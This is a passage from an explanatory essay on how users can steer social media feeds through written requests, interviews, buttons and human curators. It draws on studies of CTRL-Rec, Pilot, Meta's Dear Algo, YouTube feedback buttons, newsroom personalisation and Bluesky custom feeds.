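In a test of the method, 400 people each began by writing a plain description of a feed. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description, with written advice to think about purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. Everyone then saw the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side, in random order.

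| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Asking users questions improved their second feed, but telling them what to think about made almost no difference. The user who didn't want soccer got a second feed covering American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, because the interviewer had asked which leagues mattered. The interview group liked 56 per cent of the posts in the second feed, up from 50 per cent in the first, and disliked 22 per cent, down from 28.

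These gains are modest, and some may come from people favouring the feed they had worked harder on, as Popowski and colleagues acknowledge. The 29 per cent who preferred their first feed often had a good reason. Some found the second one repetitive. A Star Wars fan got posts with no apparent connection to Star Wars, probably because the extra requirements had diluted the one that mattered. The software had at most 20,000 posts to choose from, so a precise request could easily have too few matches.

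The interview also changed the people who took part. They rated their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because they now knew better what they wanted. Many repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them in word for word. Brown's point that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them applies here, because the interviewer also suggested answers.

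### How a request can reach the whole stock

Every one of these systems that uses a language model to judge posts has to run the model on each post separately, which is feasible for hundreds or thousands of posts but not for billions. CTRL-Rec, the system by Carroll and colleagues that adds the term w_control · v to the scoring formula, avoids this limit.

The full form of v is v(u, i, r), which measures how well item i fits user u's request r. The direct way to find v is to ask a language model about every item, but with a billion items, each new request would take a billion queries. Carroll and colleagues use the language model only in advance, to produce training examples for a model that needs much less computation. They worked with films because MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, was publicly available.

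First, one language model read the rating histories of MovieLens users and wrote requests that those people might plausibly make. The requests came in ten kinds, including passing moods, standing rules and hopes of developing a new taste. A second model then judged how well randomly chosen films fitted each request, on a scale from 1 to 5. Instead of taking its single most likely answer, Carroll and colleagues took the average of the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

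judgement = Σ n · P(n), for n from 1 to 5

If the model assigns a 60 per cent probability to a score of 4 and a 40 per cent probability to a score of 5, the judgement is the weighted average, 4.4. The 220,000 judgements collected this way are simulated, because no person said whether the film suited the request.

The next step is distillation, which means training a cheap model to reproduce an expensive one's answers. Carroll and colleagues trained two models together. One, f, turns a user and a request into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other, g, does the same for an item. Training adjusts both until

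v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose, to keep it small, that each list has two numbers, the first for clinical research and the second for local news. (Real embeddings are far longer, and their numbers have no such tidy meanings.) If the nurse asks for plenty of research and a little local news, f might be (0.9, 0.3).

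| Item | g(i) | f · g |
|---|---|---|
| Wound-care study | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.90 |
| Clinic story | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.63 |
| Angry post about the senator | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.12 |

The list for an item doesn't depend on the request, so the system can compute it once and store it. When the nurse types something new, the system only has to compute f and then do many multiplications, which computers do very fast. For ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate this is at least a hundred million times more efficient than asking a language model directly.

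This speed lets a request influence retrieval. The system can compare the nurse's sentence with every available item and add the best matches to the candidate pool, so a nursing journal can get in even if the nurse has never clicked on one. However, the faster model reproduces the slower one's standard for a good match, along with any errors added in training.

Mixing v with the engagement score was awkward because their values were spread very differently. Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films separately by each measure and then blending the two rankings.

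In their first test, a simulation, they picked two MovieLens users at random and measured how close the first user's top ten films could come to the second's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Letting another language model also write requests, and revise them up to three times, closed 30 to 45 per cent of the remaining gap. The requests can therefore change a feed substantially, but the simulated user was shown the exact feed it was aiming for, which real users can't be.

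The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with CTRL-Rec and the ordinary filters, and eight minutes with the filters alone, in varying order.

| Measure | With CTRL-Rec | Filters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
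| Effort (out of 7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were small enough to be chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that users gained control without any loss of engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate loss. Marking a film also takes no effort, so users may mark films they then put off watching, as the researcher who kept *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months would have done.

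The study also may not show how well requests and past ratings work together. It used a w_control of 0.995, and if that is the request's share in the blend of rankings, people's past ratings had almost no influence. Film enthusiasts choosing among well-known films are also an easier case than a feed of hour-old posts, since language models' training data probably includes plenty of writing about those films.

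### Where the reading goes wrong

Suppose the nurse writes: "Nursing research and news from my town. Less political anger, but keep anything constructive. And I just love being called a hero." A language model could misinterpret nearly every phrase.

| The nurse's words | A possible reading | The result |
|---|---|---|
| "Nursing research" | Studies with "nursing" in the title | Papers on breastfeeding |
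| "Less political anger" | Fewer hostile posts about policy | A colleague's furious account of unsafe staffing disappears |
| "Anything constructive" | Polite posts that propose a solution | Calm posts from lobbyists stay |
| "I just love being called a hero" | More posts that praise nurses | A great many posts that praise nurses |

A vague term is the easiest problem to fix. If a nurse asks for papers on nursing, the system interviewing the nurse can ask which kind is meant. If it doesn't, the nurse can easily see that the results include papers on breastfeeding.

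Exceptions are harder, because the nurse would have to think of the colleague's post before seeing it. If a rule hides the post, the nurse may never find out that the post needed an exception. The richest version of Pilot therefore marks where it has hidden something and reports how much of the pool each rule removes. One participant was about to add more filters when they noticed from this information that an existing filter had matched nothing.

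A model can misread irony in the user's request or in the posts. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Popowski and colleagues treat sarcasm as a matter of taste and say the interviewer should ask how much of it the user wants. A good current model would probably see that the nurse is joking about heroes, but it may misread a post that says only "Great job, senator", since people misread such posts too.

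"Constructive" is difficult for a different reason, because people may not agree on which posts qualify. The closest evidence comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who had five people label posts for 12 of the values and compared the language model's ratings with the average of theirs. The two matched on whether a value was present in 81.2 per cent of cases. On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's average error was lowest for physical needs such as food and sleep (0.28) and highest for "Restraint" (0.75).

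The model's average error across the 12 values was 0.45, while each person's rating differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. Kolluri and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the model performs at least as well as a single human annotator. But it also means that people disagree a good deal about which posts show a given value, so a model that matched the average perfectly would still be wrong about one person, such as the nurse, fairly often. The study used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind today's best models. A newer model would presumably make fewer outright mistakes, but it couldn't remove the disagreement between people.

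When a user asks for "constructive" posts without defining the word, the model in practice applies its own definition. If that definition favours a polite tone, so will the feed of every user who types the word. Bridging, which favours posts that people from opposed groups both value, doesn't rely on a model's definition, but it requires data on which people valued which posts.

Ranking causes a different sort of error, because a ranked list of five always has five entries, even when there are few good matches. When Carroll and colleagues asked CTRL-Rec for films with a green ogre, it returned two Shrek films followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, none of which has one. The error is obvious and harmless with films, but the nurse might mistake a page of loosely related health posts for the best research available that day.

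### Correcting the filter

Misreadings are bound to happen, so it matters a good deal whether the user can spot and repair them. In Pilot, a language model can propose rules based on a written request, but each rule takes effect only if the user accepts it. The system then ranks items with fixed arithmetic. Goyal and colleagues tested a basic version with seven people, then used what they learned to build three versions, each with all the features of the one before. Ten people, including two from the first study, used all three in a session of about 75 minutes.

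| Version | What the user can do | Trusted its interpretation | Said it interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Choose sources and press one of four preference buttons on a post | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B | Also write keyword and author rules or a request, and edit a list of stored preferences | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| C | Also match by topic, set weights, react to one part of a post, see why a post appeared and restore earlier settings | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

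The exact counts mean little with so few participants, particularly as everyone used version A first. Participants' comments are more informative. The buttons in version A recorded a judgement without the reason for it, and seven people saw the system infer the wrong reason. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Version C let people specify what they meant. For example, one participant who saw a post about both Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for less of one and more of the other.

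Four participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding, because they had to keep correcting rules that hadn't worked as intended. Participants disagreed about numerical weights. One badly missed them in the version without them, because pressing plus or minus was easier than finding the right word. Another, who had just set a weight without reading the number, felt that the system should do the calibrating.

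When participants had every control available, most set a general direction with the broader ones and then used the buttons to trim what came up. Goyal and colleagues expect the button presses to build up "preference debt", because each press stores a small rule, and after a few weeks the rules may contradict one another or no longer match what the person wants. The nurse who pressed "rarely show" on a dozen posts during an election might find local politics missing when the council votes on the clinic.

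One participant expected to spoil their own feed in this way and to go into the settings every couple of days to fix it. Most thought they would look at the stored preferences every week or two. The study ended with the session, so nobody knows whether they would. The experiments on the value library, the interviews and CTRL-Rec were also over within an hour or so, and Bonsai's trial lasted at most 25 days for each participant. That is long enough to find out whether people can describe a feed and like what they get, but not whether the nurse would still use and maintain one a year later.

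## Why stated objectives give way to behaviour

Social networks once relied heavily on a stated preference. People chose which accounts to follow, and the feed showed them what those accounts posted. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, describes the change in a June 2026 essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. TikTok built its main feed on recommendations from the start, and YouTube switched in 2016. Instagram worked recommendations into its feed in 2020 and 2021, and X and Threads followed in 2023. People could still follow accounts, but Mosseri writes that following "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the feed.

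The nurse can follow three nursing journals and still see few of their posts, because the feed now ranks them against strangers' posts that draw more clicks. A written request could come to have little effect in the same way, even if no one at the platform decided to ignore it.

### What Meta does with a request

Meta has added tools to Facebook, Instagram and Threads that let users request changes to their feeds. The first to accept requests in plain sentences was Dear Algo, added to Threads in February 2026. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed adjusts for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. In June, Threads added Your Algo, whose requests last one, three or seven days.

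Instagram's Your Algorithm tool shows people the topics it infers they care about and lets them add or remove some. It started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook users have been able to type requests since October. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Facebook may also ask people why they marked a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). That should prevent some of the wrong guesses that Pilot's users encountered when they pressed a button without giving a reason.

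Meta has published less about how much a request counts against everything else in the ranking:

| Tool | Documented effect |
|---|---|
| Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons (2022) | Temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it |
| Survey-trained interest model for Facebook Reels (January 2026) | Serves as one input to ranking and gives videos of high predicted interest a "modest boost" |
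| Dear Algo on Threads (February 2026) | Adjusts the feed for three days |
| Your Algorithm on Facebook (November 2026) | Gives a newly added topic extra weight for a limited period |

Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company on the 2022 buttons, which Facebook has since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". The description of the Reels model comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The information about extra weight for new topics comes from a Meta engineering post, which Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) summarises.

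These statements suggest that a request adds to a score that otherwise depends mostly on predicted engagement. This is an inference. When Meta announced Dear Algo, it didn't state how much weight a request carries, and the "modest boost" applies to a prediction trained on surveys, which Meta may treat quite differently from a typed request.

### A few requests and a great many clicks

The simplest user controls seem to have more users than most arguments about such controls allow, since those arguments begin with the claim that hardly anyone uses them. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States about the "Not interested" button. Of these, 44 per cent didn't know it existed, but 82.8 per cent of those who did had used it, or about 46 per cent of the whole sample. The rest had never given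 YouTube even this much instruction, so the default settings matter far more for them.

Even people who press such buttons do so rarely compared with everything else they do. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less", Meta (2022) explained that the buttons gave its engineers fewer data points to train on than likes and other interactions, which "generate billions of examples". If the nurse sees 35 posts an evening on 300 evenings a year, the system records 10,500 posts that the nurse clicked on, lingered over or passed by. One button press a week adds only 52 data points. Unless the designers give the presses much more weight, a model trained on both will mostly reflect the nurse's other behaviour.

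Past behaviour also affects what people ask for. Facebook builds a list of each user's interests from what they have done in the app, then lets them edit it. The nurse would probably find politics on the list and could remove it. But if the nurse has never clicked on a story about the town council, local news may be missing from the list, and the nurse may forget to ask for it.

### What a short request leaves open

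The nurse types "more nursing" and nothing else. If a platform adds this to its scoring formula as CTRL-Rec does, the difference between the scores of two posts, i and j, is

score(i) − score(j) = [E(i) − E(j)] + w_control · [v(i) − v(j)]

where E is the part of the score that comes from predicted engagement and v is how well the post fits the request. A study of wound care and a furious thread about hospital managers are both about nursing. If they fit the request equally well, the second bracket is zero, and engagement alone decides which comes first, however high w_control is. The nurse gets more posts about nursing, with the most provocative ones near the top.

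The same is true of posts that have nothing to do with the request. A longer request, or an interview like the one Popowski and colleagues tested, would settle only some of these cases.

Where the request does distinguish between two posts, the outcome depends on the weight. In the earlier example, the clinic story overtakes the angry post about the senator once w_control passes about 0.09. Suppose the platform tries three values on people like the nurse, with these invented results:

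| w_control | Top post | Minutes per evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Angry post | 30 |
| 0.05 | Angry post | 31 |
| 0.10 | Clinic story | 29 |

A team that chooses the setting by how many minutes people spend on the feed will pick 0.05. People read a little longer because they find a few more posts they welcome further down, and the angry post at the top still holds their attention. The platform could truthfully report that requests affect the feed and that people spend more time on it, even though the nurse would still see the senator first.

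There is no public evidence that Meta has set the weight on a request in this way. The nearest evidence is that Meta lists higher rates of likes, shares and follows among the benefits of its Reels model. If a company judges survey data partly by whether it raises engagement, it may well judge requests the same way. The Reels result also shows that serving people's interests and raising engagement can go together. Granting a request for "more podcasts" might do both, but granting a request for less political anger, from someone who clicks on it most evenings, is much more likely to reduce engagement.

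Weights can also change. Meta states in its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, that the models and their input signals change frequently. A request that works well this month could count for less after the next revision.

### A pool chosen for engagement

Some posts drop out before ranking begins. Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026) describes a retrieval system that finds items similar to the user's interests, removes any that aren't eligible, and scores the rest by how likely the user is to engage with them in several ways. Only the highest-scoring items go on to ranking.

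Suppose there are 500 new nursing posts tonight, and retrieval keeps the 20 with the highest predicted engagement. If a new wound-care study is in 200th place, retrieval drops it before the ranking formula is applied, so no change to the formula's weights can bring it back. A nurse reading the feed may reasonably conclude that there was no new research.

Platforms can avoid this by also using the request in retrieval, as CTRL-Rec does. Meta already does something similar on Reels, where its survey-trained model helps find more candidates that match people's interests. When a request is unusual, using it in retrieval could matter more than giving it a higher weight in ranking.

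### Requests that run out

Meta's examples of Dear Algo requests are for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. A three-day limit makes sense for these. But the nurse wants nursing research every week, and keeping that request active all year would take about 122 public posts on Dear Algo, or weekly renewals on Your Algo even at its longest setting. Having to post publicly is a further deterrent, since a recovering gambler, for example, would have to keep telling his followers that he wants to see less betting.

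PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* suggests that the three-day limit keeps people's feeds from becoming too different, which could weaken the network. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine in *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the team was still working out the ideal length. He said that if people engage with lots of the posts they requested, "it should teach the main algo" to keep showing them.

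In effect, a request gets a three-day trial, and the user's behaviour decides whether it lasts. If the nurse reads two research summaries and replies to a dozen arguments in that time, the feed will probably go back to what it was. Requests to see less of something may be even less likely to last. When the angry posts are gone, the nurse has no chance to ignore them, so the main system gets little new evidence that the nurse doesn't want them.

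Platforms can also reset the settings that users choose. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, a Dutch court found that Meta was switching people who had chosen such a feed back to the usual one. The court called this a "dark pattern", a design that works against users' choices, and ordered Meta to keep the setting users had chosen.

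### Testing the buttons

In the same article, Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on technology and peacebuilding, describes a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" more than 100 times, but the distressing medical posts kept coming. One person's experience can't show how well such a button usually works, but two larger studies of YouTube give a better idea.

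The older study is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), for which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or none in the control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones each group had rejected.

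| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

One of the two strongest options blocks a source, and the other deletes part of the behavioural record that YouTube uses to make its predictions. The two that only express dislike did much less. YouTube responded that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair concern, but someone who presses "Not interested" probably expects more than an 11 per cent reduction.

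Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they used automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the home page. It had little effect on the recommendations that appear next to a video while it plays.

The two studies measured different things, and YouTube may have changed between them. But part of the gap could also come from how the accounts were used. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and never went back to watching the topic, while some of Mozilla's volunteers presumably kept watching videos much like those they had rejected. If so, the button works best for users who, unlike the nurse, already behave in line with their stated preferences.

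Neither study covers the newer tools that accept written requests. Mozilla's design would work well for testing them, since it needs only a group whose requests reach the platform and a control group whose requests don't.

### Steering by refusal

In Ali Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, the service maximises engagement rather than honouring requests. Users can influence it only by changing which items bring it the most engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' account, each user has a reflective system that decides whether to start an item and an impulsive system that decides how long to continue.

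Suppose there are two kinds of item. The tempting kind, a, holds everyone's attention longer. The other kind, b, is worth more to users like the nurse, so r(b) is greater than r(a). Other users really prefer a and always accept it. The service starts with a guess about which type of user it has and updates that guess after each acceptance or refusal.

If enough users are like the nurse, their refusals make item a unprofitable as an opening choice, so the service shows them item b from the start. The difficult case is a group too small to change the service's opening choice, so that the service opens with a. The nurse can accept a every time and get r(a) at each step. Or the nurse can refuse, which brings nothing now but shows that the nurse isn't one of the users who prefer a. After a refusal, the service switches to b, because it earns nothing from items the nurse refuses.

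Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the nurse discounts rewards for each step they lie in the future. Refusing is better if

γ · r(b)/(1 − γ) > r(a)/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the user takes into account. The condition becomes

horizon > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

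If r(b) is 1 and r(a) is 0.9, the nurse has to look more than 10 steps ahead to see that refusing *a* is worthwhile. A nurse with a shorter horizon will accept *a* every time and collect 90 over a hundred items, when one refusal at the start would have brought 99.

Shirali then adds a small button that costs the user c to press, in time or effort. Pressing it tells the service what kind of user this is, so the nurse no longer has to refuse a outright. But the nurse still has to accept it seldom enough that b earns the service more. If a holds attention twice as long as b, that means accepting it just under half the time. With c at 0.05, the first step is now worth about 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.40 instead of nothing. The required horizon falls to

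(r(b) − 0.40)/(r(b) − r(a)) = 0.60/0.10 = 6

The same calculation with other values shows where the button helps:

| Value of a, when b is worth 1 | How long a holds attention, compared with b | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2 times | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 10 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 2 times | 100 | 55.5 |

The button makes little difference when the tempting item holds attention ten times as long, because the nurse still has to refuse it more than nine times out of ten. The button therefore helps least with the most absorbing content. The last row is less serious than it looks, because a user who gives in loses only 0.01 per item.

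In this model, pressing the button has no effect if the nurse keeps accepting every tempting item. The service has exact information about what the nurse would prefer, but it keeps showing *a* because *a* still brings more engagement.

The results depend on some strong assumptions. Users know what each kind of item is worth to them, keep the same intention throughout a session and commit to a strategy. The service knows the strategy of every type of user and always makes its best response, so it already knows what a press means. It judges a user's type by whether they accept items, ignoring how long they stay. The case worked out here has only two kinds of item, and content creators don't adapt to the game. A real platform would have to learn the meaning of a button from the scarce data that Meta's engineers described, so users might have to press it more than once before the platform responds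 correctly. The figures of 10 and 6 illustrate how a low-effort signal can help, and are not estimates of how patient real users need to be.

### Would better controls be enough?

Slachmuijlder argues that people use controls that are intuitive, and she rejects the idea that users are too apathetic for controls to matter. She quotes the call in *Better Feeds* for good defaults, visible controls and meaningful choices. Her argument is a reasonable reply to the claim that low use proves people are content with their feeds, since some people may never have found the controls.

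The research she cites doesn't quite establish the point, though. The 19 participants in the CTRL-Rec study liked the control, but they tried it because researchers had asked them to, so the study doesn't show how many people would open it unprompted. Her other example is a 2021 study of recommender systems by Tsai and Brusilovsky, in which explanations combined with controls made users feel more competent and autonomous and increased their trust. Those effects are worthwhile, but they aren't a measure of how much people use the controls, and neither is MySky's count of daily users.

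The YouTube survey supports her better. If the 44 per cent who had never heard of "Not interested" learned about it and used it at the same rate as everyone else, the share who had ever used it would rise from about 46 to 83 per cent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people annoyed with their recommendations are more likely to have already looked for a button. Still, visibility seems likely to make a real difference. Facebook has now put its new tools in the menu on every post, where more people should come across them.

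Changing a default can affect people who never open a settings menu. In October 2026, Threads changed its main feed to show more posts from the accounts people follow (bdnews24.com, 2026, in Bangla). Many users were delighted to see people they had chosen. Some thought bots had vanished after a cyberattack on the Russian technology company Yandex, until Meta explained that it had changed the algorithm. Such a change would have helped the nurse's journals without the nurse doing anything. But Meta made the choice for everyone at once and could reverse it just as easily.

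A visible control or a better default does not guarantee that a request will last, reach the candidate pool or outweigh the nurse's clicks. That depends on what the platform does after the nurse presses the button. Slachmuijlder suggests that platforms check in with users, perhaps once a month, which would at least let the nurse confirm a standing request before it lapsed. She also describes a model law from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published *Better Feeds*. The law would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make a feed match its users' expressed preferences. A platform whose button prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations would have to explain why it had not prevented more.

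## Human curators

The nurse could rely on someone who already reads the research and knows the town instead of the platform. Four kinds of people do this work online. Paid editors lay out a news site's front page. Individuals keep newsletters, playlists, lists of accounts or custom feeds, mostly in their spare time. Moderators decide what belongs in a community. Crowds vote on items, and a site ranks them by the result.

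| Curator | What they can judge that clicks don't show | What limits their reach | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid editor | Whether a story matters, before anyone has read it | Salaries, and one front page for all readers | An employer, who depends on subscribers or advertisers |
| Individual | Whether a study in their own field is any good | Spare time | Followers, who can leave |
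| Moderator | Whether an angry post is fair, given who wrote it and why | Work that grows with the membership | The community and the platform that hosts it |
| Voting crowd | Whether readers thought an item deserved attention | How many people see an item early on | Nobody in particular |

Language models can now imitate some of this. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) had 30 experienced editors rate news stories and found that models could replicate their decisions, particularly when ranking articles. But a model rating a finished article can use only what is in the article, while the local editor may remember that the health board denied the clinic's closure last month, and can send a reporter to ask why.

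Suppose the nurse follows three curators: the editor of the local paper, who sends a morning newsletter; a retired ward sister who runs a custom feed of new nursing studies; and the moderators of a forum for hospital staff. The editor leads with the clinic's closure on the day the board announces it, before there are any clicks for an algorithm to learn from. The ward sister leaves out a popular wound-care study because it followed too few patients. The moderators know the ward, so they keep a colleague's furious account of unsafe staffing that a filter for anger might have hidden.

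The nurse also loses a lot by relying on these curators. Everyone gets the same newsletter, so the nurse gets the football news too. The forum's members enjoy complaining about managers, and in a bad week the complaints fill the top of the page. None of the three curators knows who the nurse's friends are, so the nurse has to find friends' posts elsewhere. The ward sister never worked in mental health and seldom notices papers on it, so the nurse seldom sees any.

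More curators would help with that last problem only if they miss different things. If three research feeds each independently miss a fifth of the good studies, all three will miss the same study only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the curators all rely on the same two journals, the nurse could still miss nearly a fifth of the good studies.

### Editors and algorithms on the same page

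*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment of more than 20 weeks that compared an editor with an algorithm at a major German news outlet. Each time a reader opened the home page, the site randomly showed either the editor's order, which was the same for everyone, or a version in which an algorithm could fill the fourth slot and reorder everything below it. The editor controlled the top three stories in both versions.

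The algorithm drew about 4 per cent more clicks on that slot than the editor did, but the gain depended on how much data the site had on the reader. It was 18.5 per cent for readers with around 50 visits on record, while the editor did better with readers who had little data on record. The editor also did better on days with surprising news and during a week when a coding bug left the algorithm without fresh personal data. So the editor was good at predicting what readers in general would click on, and the algorithm needed personal data to do better.

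Clicks are a poor measure of an editor's judgment, however. An editor who gives the fourth slot to a story about the clinic because the town needs to know about it would get fewer clicks than an algorithm that put a celebrity divorce there.

The German algorithm also narrowed the range of subjects each reader clicked on, and the effect grew as people returned. A later test in Norway, reported in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025), found that some personalisation spread readers' attention more evenly across the sections of the newspaper Aftenposten. Both results can be true, because Claussen and colleagues measured the variety in each person's reading, while the Norwegian figure pools all readers. The pooled figure can look varied even if one person reads only about football and another only about opera.

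Friends who share articles are also curators, in a small way. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) compared their choices with an algorithm's in a large field experiment. The algorithm showed people less content that was new to them than their friends did, but they engaged with so much more of it that they ended up engaging with more new content. A friend with wide tastes may therefore send a varied selection that the recipient never opens.

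### The pressure of audience figures

Aftenposten's front page also shows how audience figures get into editorial work. Editors place the first four stories by hand, along with three or four others further down, and they choose the pool from which software fills the remaining places, up to 90 per cent of the page. Before the test, the software ranked that pool by

score = 0.50 · popularity + 0.25 · recency + 0.25 · performance

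where each part runs from 0 to 100. Popularity counts recent clicks, and performance is the share of people who click on the story when they see it. Recency combines a story's age with the news value that a journalist gave it on publication. Here are two stories with invented values:

| | Weight | Clinic closure | Football transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
| Recency and news value | 0.25 | 100 | 40 |
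| Performance | 0.25 | 30 | 60 |
| **Score** | | **42.5** | **65.0** |

The clinic story has the highest possible score for recency and news value but still loses by a wide margin, because three quarters of the weight depends on clicks. A journalist who wants it to rank higher can ask an editor to place it by hand or write a headline that more people will click on. The newspaper has 175,000 online subscribers and a stated mission to strengthen democracy, so this kind of drift can happen even at a business that doesn't depend on advertising alone.

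The test lasted 34 days and covered about 58,000 subscribers. Half of them got a ranking in which a personal prediction made up a cautious 20 per cent of the score. At that weight, the clinic story's personal score would have to be more than 90 points higher than the football story's to overtake it. Even so, the share of displayed stories that people clicked on rose from 52 to 60 per cent. Most of that increase came from people scrolling past fewer stories, since clicks per reader rose by only about 1 per cent.

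The nurse would notice a different result, a drop in local news. Without personalisation, the section for local news from Oslo was the third most displayed but only ninth in clicks. With personalisation, it fell to eighth in display, while football replaced politics among the ten most displayed sections. The old ranking had shown people more local news than their clicks justified, and the new one largely stopped doing so. Holzleitner and colleagues left hand-placed stories out of their data, so editors may still have kept important local stories at the top. For the same reason, we can't tell from the test whether editors began to follow the clicks in their own choices.

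Newsrooms set limits on personalization. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, found that editors had a central role everywhere except at news aggregators. Editors helped write the rules for matters such as sensitive topics, and one engineer accepted that "editors decide what the public should know". Aftenposten's team kept the personalized share at 20 per cent, partly because readers might otherwise miss big news outside their usual interests. Such limits last only as long as the people who set them can justify them when new figures come in.

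### What people have built on Bluesky

Bluesky is the best example of a platform where anyone can become a curator. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains how custom feeds work. When a reader opens one, Bluesky sends a request to the feed maker's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for Bluesky to display. The maker can produce that list however they like. Most write a rule that selects posts containing certain words or hashtags, and some keep a list of approved accounts.

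Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, counted 40,398 feeds in the spring of 2024, a year after the feature appeared. By January 2026 there were at least 88,302, the work of 41,955 people, according to Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. Bluesky doesn't reveal who subscribes to a feed, so they used the number of people who had "liked" it as a substitute:

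| Likes | Feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 37,801 | 42.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 9,908 | 11.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,239 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, nearly 4 per cent of the total. Likes are a rough measure, since people can read a feed daily without liking it, or like it and never come back. Few likes don't always mean a feed has failed, since many makers started with a feed for their own use. One told Zhou and colleagues that they used to create and delete feeds "just for the hype of it". A feed that only the nurse's ward reads could serve its readers very well.

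Abandoned feeds are harder to count. In 2024, 9 per cent of feeds had never contained a post and another 22 per cent had contained none in the past month. In the 2026 data, 24 per cent were empty. Some of these probably work, because certain personalised feeds show nothing to a researcher's blank account, and many feeds discard posts after a few days. An abandoned feed can also look active, because a keyword rule keeps collecting posts long after its maker has lost interest. Some makers describe their approach as "set it and forget it". Spammers attach popular hashtags to advertisements, so a neglected feed may slowly fill with spam while looking as busy as ever.

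Engagement is the only measure of quality for these feeds, because nobody rated their posts. Posts in feeds whose makers also contribute had a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies, against 1.6 in the rest. Zhou and colleagues link this to makers who greet newcomers, settle disputes and want to build a community. One maker compared the job to being a librarian who asks people to keep their voices down. This work may well make a feed livelier, but people are also more likely to post in a feed that is already lively.

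The curators in turn rely on a few other people. In 2024 a single free service, SkyFeed, hosted 86 per cent of all feeds. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed makers, of whom only three had built their own systems. Some of the others didn't fully understand the filters they had written, and one avoided changing the settings for that reason.

### Why curators drift or stop

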